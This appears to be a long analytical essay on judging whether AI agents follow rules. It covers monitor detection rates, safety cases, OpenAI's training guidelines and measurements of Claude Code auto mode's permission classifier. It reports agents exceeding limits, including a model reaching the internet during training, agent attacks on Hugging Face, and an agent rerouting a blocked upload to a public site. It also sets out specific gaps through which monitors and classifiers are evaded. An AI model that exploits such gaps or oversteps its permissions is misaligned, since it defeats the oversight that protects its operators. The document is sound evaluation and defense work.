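A company can easily overestimate $r$, because a violation must pass through several steps before anyone reacts to it. Suppose the log captures 90% of violations, the monitor reads half of the transcripts, it flags 80% of the violations it reads, and people recognize 90% of those. Multiplying the four shares gives an $r$ of about 0.32, even though no single step misses more than half. The company can estimate the shares for the later steps by planting known violations and counting the alarms, provided the planted cases are about as hard to notice as real ones.

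The average detection rate can also mislead. A monitor that catches 80% of violations overall may catch every upload of a whole file but miss every upload split into small pieces. For split uploads, $r$ is zero, so a period without alerts, however long, puts no limit on how many have occurred.

Anthropic's reports on its own agents show why coverage matters. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that the monitoring does not cover all use of agents and can be disabled in simple ways. Anthropic gives the details only in an unredacted version. According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating for misaligned behavior all occurred in a part of its systems where monitoring sampled only 0.2% of activity. A monitor that reads a random 0.2% of transcripts would have an $r$ of 0.002 even if it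 caught every violation it read, as in the last row of the table. The report also discusses an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log.

Anthropic let a staff member of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, attack its monitoring for three weeks in February and March. The tester found several new weaknesses, and according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has repaired some of them. Until it repairs the rest, a record with few or no incidents is weaker evidence about an agent that tries to avoid detection than about one that makes honest mistakes.

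### Rare harms and changed conditions

A record of real use can only contain what has already happened. If the coding agent publishes the company's code, the log may document the event perfectly, but the code is still public. Rare violations also take a long time to appear. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and breaks a rule once in a million actions will break one about every 2.7 years on average. If reviewers catch only a tenth of violations, the company will wait about 27 years on average to detect one.

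Advocates of monitoring reply that serious failures often give some warning. If a gateway logs blocked uploads, the company can see that the agent is trying to send code out before it succeeds. Earlier OpenAI models gave up at the barrier that a later one got past, and a count of their failed attempts could have given warning that a more capable model might soon test it. A company can also start with one team and low-value code, then give the agent more authority as the record grows.

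This reply works for harms that build up through smaller failures of the same kind, but not when the harm itself is the first sign of trouble, as with the deleted database. Many advocates would therefore leave irreversible actions to an enforcement point and use the record to check whether it works.

Old records may also concern a system that no longer exists. Suppose the company replaced the agent's model after 28,000 of its 30,000 quiet actions. If only the last 2,000 count, and reviewers catch 80% of violations, the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 530. Even if the software stays the same, the agent's work can change, because people who have come to trust it may give it riskier tasks. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expects more agents to work with high autonomy at high risk as their use spreads beyond software. A company would learn little about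 how an agent handles payments from thousands of quiet bug fixes.

Advocates can answer that monitoring adjusts to such changes without anyone having to write new cases. It collects evidence about the new model from its first action, and the company can compare the alarm rate before and after the change. The comparison should count only actions that resemble the agent's present work, so the company has to store the model version, the available tools and the type of task with every entry. A new type of task has no such actions at first, so the company needs some other reason to let the agent begin.

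## The view that evidence must be joined in a written argument

A company that wants its agent to start handling payments has no record of the agent doing so, so it has to justify letting the agent start with other evidence. People who favor safety cases want the company to write that justification down. Their strongest reason is that none of the four kinds of evidence covers all five parts of the enforcement claim. For instance, a proof about the gateway doesn't show that the formal rule matches what managers meant, and tests of the gateway don't show that every action reaches it.

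If nobody states how the pieces of evidence fit together, readers will decide for themselves, and they will often conclude too much. Suppose a vendor's brochure lists a proof, a benchmark score, a failed attack and a year without incidents. A customer may conclude that the product is safe, even if the proof is about the gateway, the benchmark tested the model, the attack targeted last year's version, and the year without incidents involved a configuration the customer doesn't use. In a written argument, the vendor must connect each piece of evidence to a particular claim, so readers can see which claims have no evidence.

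### The parts of a case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three main parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is a test result, record or other item that establishes relevant facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence or smaller claims to the claim.

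People most often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. "The gateway blocked all 3,000 forbidden uploads in the test" is evidence, and "the gateway blocks every forbidden upload" is a claim. To connect them, the company needs a reason to think that untested uploads are like the tested ones, for example that the gateway checks only the destination address against a list. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found this gap in a published template for AI safety cases, where the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument in between.

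A case also contains assumptions, which are statements the argument needs but does not support. A defeater is a stated reason why the argument might fail, and it can apply to any part of the case. Finding the company's code on a public site would contradict the claim itself. If the testers ran an old version of the gateway, their evidence does not apply to the current one. If code can leave without passing through the gateway, the evidence may be accurate, but the conclusion no longer follows from it.

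### A small case for the coding agent

The top claim is that code does not leave the company. To make this testable, the company limits the claim to what the coding agent, as currently configured, does on the build servers. The five parts of the enforcement claim then become five supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The written rule matches what managers meant | A definition of company code and a list of 12 permitted addresses, both signed by managers | The company controls all 12 addresses, and none passes files on |
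| 2. Everything the agent sends out reaches the gateway | A network diagram | The servers have no other connection to the outside |
| 3. The gateway blocks every address not on the list | A review of its code, and 3,000 forbidden uploads, all blocked | The gateway in use runs the code that engineers reviewed |
| 4. Neither the agent nor an outsider can alter the gateway or its list | A two-week attack that failed, by a team that had found a flaw planted in another copy | Real attackers are no more skilled than the team |
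| 5. Somebody would notice a failure within a day | Nightly review of the gateway's log, in which reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted entries | Real violations are as easy to notice as planted ones |

The argument for the top claim uses the first four claims. If everything the agent sends reaches the gateway, if the gateway passes only traffic to the 12 addresses, if nobody can change this, and if the company controls those addresses, then the agent cannot send code outside. The fifth claim limits the harm if one of the other four is wrong, but it doesn't help show that code stays in.

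The case has a gap, even though its design review, test, attack and operating record were each done competently. It assumes that the servers have no other connection to the outside. The only support for that assumption is a diagram engineers drew in March to show the network they planned to build, and nobody has checked the servers since.

Suppose that in June another team gave the servers a direct connection to a public software library, to make builds faster. A program that the agent runs could now send files out without going through the gateway. Claim 2 would then be false, and the top claim would lose its support, even if no code had left yet.

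None of the other evidence could have revealed the June connection, because the testers sent their 3,000 uploads to the gateway, the outside team attacked a copy of the gateway, and the reviewers read the gateway's log. These three pieces of evidence seemed separate, but they all depended on one line in a diagram, so more test uploads would not have helped. The reviewer can defeat the case without finding the June connection, because the company is the one claiming that no such connection exists.

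The company can repair the case by supporting the assumption. It could configure the servers to refuse every connection except the one to the gateway, and run a nightly program that tries to reach an outside machine by other routes. It could instead narrow the top claim to "code does not leave through the gateway", which is true but much less useful to a customer, or keep confidential code off those servers until somebody has checked them. Whichever it chooses, the document should keep the defeater beside its answer, so that the next engineer who wants a faster connection can see what the change would break.

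Network isolation has failed in this way at OpenAI. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 a model reached the live internet during a training run because of a configuration error. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. In terms of the small case above, claim 2 failed and claim 5 held. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a test of the isolation assumption in which teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from inside the training system.

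### From reactors to language models

According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of cars, medical systems and other products later adopted them. Safety cases suit regulators who set a goal and leave companies to show how they have met it, instead of prescribing every design detail.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues applied the method to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024), which sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer might argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. An enforcement claim needs the second kind of argument. The third concerns compliance, and a case that argues for one and concludes the other should not be convincing. The UK AI Security Institute made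 safety cases a research topic the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks.

Lee and colleagues think the classical method needs changes to fit AI. An aircraft engineer starts from a specification and divides a claim about the whole into claims about the parts, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They also often lack a known right answer to test against, so they argue by comparison. For instance, they may argue that the agent leaks no more code than human programmers do, although nobody has certified the programmers. The supplier may also change the model without asking the company that wrote the case. The paper therefore offers templates and a vocabulary of claims, arguments and evidence. It distinguishes claims of fact, claims that the system stays within a limit, and claims about what the system can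 do. A claim that the coding agent follows its rule about uploads is of the second kind. A claim that the agent lacks the skill to get past the gateway would be of the third kind, and the next model could make it false, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model.

Feakins and colleagues attribute the problems with AI safety cases less to AI itself than to the established safety methods that AI researchers have left out. They argue that most AI safety cases start when the model is finished. Developers test it, find nothing alarming, and conclude that it is safe to release. In aviation, tests are one step in an argument that runs from the first design decisions until the aircraft is scrapped, and test flights without a crash are not enough to show that an aircraft is safe. They also object to making a separate case for one stage, such as initial training, because decisions at one stage affect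 the risks at others. Researchers justify AI safety cases by pointing to the use of safety cases for reactors and aircraft, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if researchers borrow the name and not the methods.

The two papers seem to conflict because engineers can't give design reasons for abilities they never designed, but the conflict is smaller for enforcement claims. People wrote the gateway, chose the permitted addresses and connected the servers, so for those parts the company can give the design reasons Feakins and colleagues want. It needs Lee and colleagues' methods mainly where a model does the checking or where the claim depends on what the agent can't do.

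### What OpenAI wants to wait for a case

OpenAI set out guidelines for its own training on September 28, 2026, after its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July and several later incidents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it doesn't yet know how to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new abilities bring new complexity.

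*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains that the documentation should cover three technical areas. For alignment training, developers should show that they have looked for flawed tasks that reward cheating and have tracked whether the model recognizes tests. For containment, they should secure the isolated environments in which the model works and the surrounding infrastructure, and keep probing both for gaps. They should also store records of the agents' actions so that nobody can alter them. For monitoring, they need a system that catches known kinds of misbehavior, sets a deadline for answering urgent alerts, and stops the run automatically if nobody responds in time.

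Another staff member then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should have a plan to pause every affected run at once.

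Under these rules, a defeater could stop work, which most safety cases don't achieve. But they don't cover the coding agent's customers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and not to the use of finished models, inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the list but doubted that completing it all would make a sufficient case for a very advanced system. He also wanted prevented attempts to count as incidents.

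By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. It has also engaged outside assessors to complement the cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A record showing no attempts would mean little if monitors could not detect that reasoning.

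### Authors who look for support

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the main objection to the method in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), which is that it encourages confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe, as the writers of a safety case do, tend to notice evidence that it is safe and to read ambiguous results in its favor. Leveson would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, because they would then look for evidence in different places. She also found little evidence that safety cases had made systems safer.

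The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems and its partners had finished a safety case for the aircraft type the year before. It left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Many of those involved believed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for some thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork and did not examine the design.

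Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety". They also cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence. They answer that a proper safety case grows out of the search for hazards, and that one written afterwards to justify a decision was never good. This is true, but it doesn't answer Leveson. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case also had a process for finding hazards, and they carried it out badly because they thought they already knew the result.

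*Assurance 2.0* (2020) and later papers by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby offer a more direct reply by making the search for defeaters part of the method. Authors must record each serious doubt and either remove its cause, show that it is mistaken, or accept it openly as a remaining risk. Reviewers can also build a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. The authors should stop only when they can give good reasons to think that no further information would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. Any gap must then be stated as a claim that somebody can challenge. In the coding agent's case, this rule would have required the authors to state "the servers have no other connection" as a separate claim and find evidence for it.

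This answers much of the objection, since Leveson's search for danger becomes a required part of the case. OpenAI's dissent report applies the same idea. But authors can fill a list of defeaters with easy ones, and a colleague who shares their assumptions may not think of the hard ones. Nobody forbade the Nimrod's team to raise doubts. Serious criticism also takes time. In *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case*, six outsiders used Assurance 2.0 to examine a case from Google DeepMind, and the work took about four person-months. Few companies will devote that much time to a coding agent, so they should at least focus on the assumptions that several pieces of evidence share.

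### Can a case have a numerical confidence?

Managers who read a safety case often want to know how sure they should be. If the argument is deductive, there is a simple calculation. Let $d_i$ be the doubt about supporting claim $i$, meaning the probability that it is false. The top claim can fail only if at least one supporting claim does, so

$$P(\text{top claim}) \ge 1 - \sum_i d_i$$

With 1% doubt about each of the first four claims in the coding agent's case, confidence in the top claim is at least 96%. If the doubt about claim 2 is 30% instead, that minimum drops to 67%. The minimum also falls as a case adds claims. With fifty claims and 1% doubt about each, it is 50%, and even if the doubts are independent, the chance that all fifty claims are true is about 61%.

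The calculation also shows why a very low measured error rate can mislead. Suppose managers have a doubt $x$ about the argument, and that the gateway misses a share $q$ of forbidden uploads if the argument is right. If the argument is wrong, every upload might get out. The chance that the next one does could therefore be as high as

$$x + (1-x)q$$

With $x$ at 4% and $q$ at one in a thousand, the total is about 4.1%. Three million clean tests could lower $q$ to one in a million, but the total would still be 4.0%. Almost all of the remaining risk is in the argument, which those tests don't check.

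The weakness of this approach is that the doubt figures are opinions. The 30% is one engineer's judgment of a diagram, and another might have said 5%. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for calculating confidence and showed that they can produce implausible results. They advised against relying on these methods to approve critical systems until the methods had been validated. A count of answered defeaters, such as "seven of nine", avoids false precision, but authors can raise it by adding and answering trivial doubts.

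Bloomfield and Rushby check the logic of a case first and use probabilities mainly to judge how much a piece of evidence is worth. One measure compares how likely the evidence $E$ would be if the claim $C$ were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose the outside team finds a serious flaw in the gateway 80% of the time when there is one. Finding none is then five times as likely if the gateway is sound as if it is flawed (1 divided by 0.2), which would turn even odds that it is sound into odds of five to one. The 3,000 blocked uploads are no evidence that the servers have no other connection. Their ratio for that claim is 1, because the gateway would have blocked them all whether or not another connection existed. Engineers can often see that a ratio is close to 1 without agreeing on any of the probabilities.

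Rough numbers can also help a company decide what to work on next. If the doubt about claim 2 is 30% and the others are 1% each, removing every doubt about the gateway, its list and the written rule would raise the guaranteed confidence from 67% to 70%. Checking the servers' connections well enough to cut the doubt about claim 2 to 5% would instead raise it to 92%.

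## Do the kinds of evidence agree? One permission check measured several ways

If one kind of evidence predicted the others, a company could collect the cheapest kind and skip the rest. Few products have enough separate measurements to test whether it does, but Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user approves or blocks the agent's actions, has them. Between March and October 2026, Anthropic, outside firms working with it and three teams of researchers published or contributed measurements of auto mode. The failure rates they found range from zero to 81%.

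The check affects many people because, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 12.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March 2026 version. Some actions never reach the classifier. File reads, file searches and anything the user's own narrow rules allow go ahead immediately. Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead, because people can review them later in version control.

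Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The classifier is a language model with more than 20 default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, with instructions to lean toward blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons step by step and answers again, and the second answer is final. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user.

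The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because hostile text in a file or web page could otherwise influence the decision. But removing the results can also hide information the classifier needs. Suppose a developer writes "cancel my job", and the agent looks up the running jobs and cancels number 4812. The classifier receives the request and the cancellation, but not the list that shows who owns job 4812.

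Anthropic has since given the classifier a few more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

### Ten measurements

The March account gives three figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, adds four more, two of them from outside testers. The other three figures come from researchers who chose their own cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the agent with deliberately ambiguous requests. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests the check on tool calls that the user's task did not need. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses harmful behavior hidden inside programs that the user asks the agent to run.

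| Cases | Result for auto mode | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees | 0.4% false alarms | Anthropic |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed | Anthropic |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed | Anthropic |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% missed; paid testers missed 86.4% | Anthropic, with testers hired through a vendor |
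| Real sessions that a safety system had flagged | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4%; 6.3% under manual approval | Anthropic |
| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12% missed before repairs, 7% after | Apollo Research, in a pilot with Anthropic |
| 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten attempts each | No attack succeeded | Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned |
| 142 unauthorized actions on ambiguous requests | 81% missed | Ji and colleagues |
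| Tool calls that 97 office and banking tasks did not need | 30% allowed, weighted by harm | Sharma and colleagues |
| 102 tasks with harm hidden in a program | Harm in 62.7% of tasks | Wu and colleagues |

Anthropic ran, commissioned or took part in every test with a low failure rate, and the high rates all come from outsiders. That pattern should make a reader cautious, but it does not show that anyone misreported a result, and the outsiders also chose much harder cases.

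### How much of the spread is chance

The 17% figure corresponds to nine misses in 52 actions, a small sample. Its 95% interval contains every true miss rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate:

$$\left|\frac{9}{52} - p\right| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{52}}$$

Solving for $p$ gives a range of roughly 9% to 30% for the real overreaching actions. The same calculation gives 4% to 7% for the synthetic leaks and 9% to 13% for the planted commands, if the cases in each set are independent. A true miss rate of about 12% would fit both the real actions and the planted commands, even though their measured rates, 17% and 11%, look different. Chance cannot explain the other gaps. The check handled the synthetic leaks more easily than the real actions, and Ji and colleagues report an interval of 74% to 87% for their 81%, far above the other ranges.

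Trajectory Labs reported zero successes in 720 attempts, with each of 72 scenarios run ten times. If all 720 attempts are independent, the 3/n rule puts the true success rate below about 0.4%. If the repeats add no information, there are only 72 independent cases, and the bound is about 4%.

Statisticians handle the cases in between with an effective number of trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{720}{1 + 9\rho}$$

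Here $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario. The effective number is 720 with $\rho = 0$ and 72 with $\rho = 1$. With $\rho = 0.5$ it is about 131, which gives a bound of 2.3%. Since no attack succeeded, we cannot estimate $\rho$ from the data, so the cautious choice is the 4% bound from $\rho = 1$. Sharma and colleagues likewise calculate their intervals from 97 tasks, not from thousands of tool calls.

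Even the 4% applies only to attacks like the 72 in the test. These were optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and were not adapted to the newer models in the study or to auto mode.

### Who chose the cases

Anthropic collected the 52 overreaching actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Actions that nobody noticed are missing from the set. If those are also harder for a classifier to recognize, the true miss rate for overreaching actions is higher than 17%.

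The planted commands were easier by design, because the vendor replaced one permission prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. A check that fails on such commands would be of little use. Anthropic's article does not give the number of different commands the vendor used. If there were only twenty, the 89% block rate would be based on only twenty distinct commands, and the 9% to 13% interval for the miss rate would be too narrow.

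Ji and colleagues went to the other extreme, making the danger depend entirely on whether the user's request covers the target. Their 128 requests concern four chores, such as deleting old branches or cancelling stale jobs, and each puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. For example, the user's job appears next to a colleague's job with almost the same name.

Anthropic's own analysis suggests why these cases are so hard. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. A test made up almost entirely of questions about consent should therefore produce a much higher miss rate than one made up of obviously destructive commands. The 17% and 81% figures both point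 to this weakness, although neither could have been calculated from the other.

Apollo Research's attacks fall in between. They are malicious and built to find failures, but they cover several kinds of threat. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic changed the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with a second set that Anthropic never received. On the second set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. These figures are better evidence than the overall drop from 12% to 7%, which includes attacks that Anthropic could study while fixing the classifier.

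### What counted as authorized

A miss rate depends on which actions the testers call forbidden, and the teams used different definitions. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, the user authorizes exactly the targets that match the stated ticket number, owner and environment. A request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covers only the user's own job for that ticket. A model applied this rule to each action, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

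Under this definition, the agent attempted 142 unauthorized actions. Auto mode failed to stop them in two separate ways:

- 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which never reach the classifier.
- 91 reached the classifier, which allowed 64 of them (70.3%).

The statement "the system enforces its rules" combines five claims, and these results contradict two of them. The 51 edits never reached the check, so it doesn't cover every action. The check also approved 64 actions that the rule forbids. Improving the classifier can fix only the second problem. Even a perfect classifier would have left 51 of the 142 unauthorized actions unblocked, a miss rate of 36%.

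The test setup accounts for much of that 36%. The test projects contained files that listed the running jobs and stored objects, and editing the file had the same effect as deleting the object. Agents often edited the file because they could not find the usual command. Editing a source file in an ordinary software project rarely deletes anything in a data center, so the test more closely resembles projects that store the configuration of live systems in files.

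The file edits don't explain the 64 wrong approvals. Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block include an agent that is asked to "cancel my job" and guesses which job the user meant. In the job-cancelling tasks, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unauthorized actions. The missing tool results probably contribute to these errors, because the classifier can't check who owns a job without the list of jobs.

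Sharma and colleagues count a call as excessive if the user's task does not need it. They generated excessive calls for each benign task in AgentDojo and recorded whether a defense allowed them. The score weights each call by harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible payment. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total, while four other defenses allowed between 8% and 13%. A list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on how the agent uses them, would have allowed 36%.

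Auto mode does badly on this score partly because Anthropic designed it for another purpose. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and reading a calendar unnecessarily is none of these. Counted without the weights, it allowed more than half of the unneeded calls. The same leniency makes it convenient, since it refused at most 8 of the 316 calls permitted for the tasks, the lowest share of the five defenses.

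False-alarm rates vary just as much depending on which cases are tested. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of Anthropic's 10,000 real actions, but 19.8% of the permitted actions in the stress test, or 31.9% of those that reached the classifier. Nearly all of the stress test's actions were close to the boundary of what was permitted, whereas most real actions are not. A company whose agent mostly fixes bugs should expect a rate closer to 0.4%, while one whose agent restarts production servers may see a rate closer to 19.8%.

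### What the check was compared with

The Trajectory Labs result is weak evidence about auto mode's classifier, even though it sounds like the strongest evidence for auto mode. The testers also ran Anthropic's newest models with permission checks turned off, and only 0.09% of attacks succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Anthropic says to treat these results mainly as a measurement of the underlying models.

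The same study contains better evidence about a competitor's check. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding agent Codex, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. Based on this difference, the reviewer probably stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded, although Codex did worse than Claude Code overall.

Ji and colleagues also ran their requests without auto mode. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without it and 32.8% with it. The gain of 3.1 percentage points was small partly because auto mode also blocked some legitimate work.

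Anthropic's main comparison is between auto mode and 1,053 professional testers it hired. The testers knew they were in a study but not that it concerned permission prompts, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They refused the planted command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. Requiring the testers' approval as well as auto mode's would therefore have raised the block rate only to 89.6%.

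The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

These testers had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk, so a careful owner might catch more than 13.6%. But Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests many of them don't read closely either. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so people apparently can review an agent's proposals, but not when they get hundreds of small ones a day.

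Anthropic's comparison of real sessions shows a difference in the same direction, though it is weaker evidence. The sessions are from May and June 2026 and belong to account holders who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A safety system had flagged each session for review, and a model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

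Those percentages cover only flagged sessions. If $f$ is the share of sessions that the system flags and $h$ is the share of flagged sessions with serious harm, the share of all sessions with detected serious harm is $f \times h$. Anthropic reports $h$ but not $f$. If the system flagged both modes at the same rate, detected serious harm would be about 2.6 times as common in manual sessions as in auto mode sessions. But if it flagged 2% of auto mode sessions and 0.5% of manual ones, the ranking would reverse, with 48 harmful sessions detected per 100,000 in auto mode and about 32 per 100,000 in manual mode. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

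### Safer than clicking, or enforced?

The human comparison supports the claim that auto mode is safer than habitual clicking. No reasonable correction for the testers' motivation or the choice of commands would close the gap between 89% and 13.6%. Willison (2026), a software developer who worries a great deal about attacks on coding agents, accepts this conclusion but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

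None of these tests supports the claim that auto mode is safer than careful review. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. Its August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The claim that auto mode enforces a rule requires much more than outperforming a tired user. Suppose the coding agent attempts ten forbidden actions in a year, and auto mode has a 17% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 84%. With a 9% miss rate, the favorable end of the interval, that chance is still 61%. This risk may be acceptable for mistakes that people can undo, but not for violations of the rule against sending code outside the company.

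Anthropic has tightened the check for this kind of rule. The classifier should now block sending code or secrets outside even if the user asks, which should prevent misses caused by mistakes about consent, a common cause. The classifier still has to recognize that an action is a leak, and the August article gives no new miss rate for the synthetic leaks. Auto mode has blocked at least one real leak at Anthropic, when an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

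*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a security researcher, Rehberger, published an attack on auto mode in August 2026 that succeeded in three of five runs. Anthropic reportedly answered that the feature is not a security boundary. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but one success is enough to disprove a claim that such attacks never work. A company that needs a security boundary has to use something else, such as a sandbox that gives the agent no route to the outside.

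### Which evidence predicted which

None of the 720 attacks succeeded, but auto mode would still allow some of the calls that attackers want. Sharma and colleagues submitted the calls sought by AgentDojo's attackers directly to auto mode, without first having to trick a model into making them. Auto mode would have allowed 74 of 581 attacks, or about 13%. The two results are consistent because the 720 attacks failed mostly when the model did not follow them. If a different model or a better attack led to those calls being attempted, auto mode would allow some of them. Sharma and colleagues also could not predict a defense's excess privilege from its attack success rate or from the number of ordinary tasks it let the agent finish. Their tasks involved banking, travel and office work, so the 13% may not hold for coding.

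Anthropic's description of the design was a better guide to where auto mode would fail. Readers could learn from it in March that edits inside the project skip the classifier and that the classifier receives no tool results. Those two facts were enough to predict both weaknesses that Ji and colleagues measured in April.

The October study by Wu and colleagues exposed a third. When a developer asks the agent to run "make migrate", the classifier receives that command but not the effects of the program it runs. In one task, the program also deleted three database tables, and auto mode allowed it. In August, Willison had similarly doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a harmful package that looked like a normal part of a project's setup.

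Wu and colleagues used auto mode's own rules but ran the classifier on an OpenAI model, so their 62.7% harm rate does not measure Anthropic's product. Their comparison within Claude Code is more informative. They replaced the classifier with an approver that used the same model but first ran each command in a disposable copy of the project and received a report of what changed. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% of tasks. Since the model was the same, most of the failures evidently came from missing information rather than poor judgment.

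No one could have predicted from the design how often these weaknesses would matter, since that depends on the work, or that 11% of clearly dangerous commands would get through. To get those numbers, a company has to run tests on cases like its own. The list of things that the check does not receive is a good source of such cases.

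## Can an agent's authority grow unnoticed?

The tests of auto mode measured whether a check stopped the right actions, but not whether the set of permitted actions had grown since anyone last approved it. The claim that an agent cannot gain authority nobody granted therefore needs separate evidence.

### How authority grows

Steps that are each permitted can combine into an effect that nobody permitted. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to add software libraries and edit configuration files. A reviewer could reasonably allow either change, but the two together may open a connection to the outside. To account for this, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation it can cause the surrounding system to perform, directly or through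 any login or tool it can reach. If an agent can edit a script that the build server runs, its effective authority includes whatever the build server's login can do. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the two main gaps in current designs.

New tools and changed settings also add authority, often well before the agent uses it. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, and a rising share of these tools act rather than just read. A tool can also change while keeping the same name, if someone replaces the remote service it calls. In *AI Space Physics*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that a company should decide on and record every expansion of authority, even when nothing outside the system has changed yet. A review of effects alone would miss the new authority until the agent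 used it.

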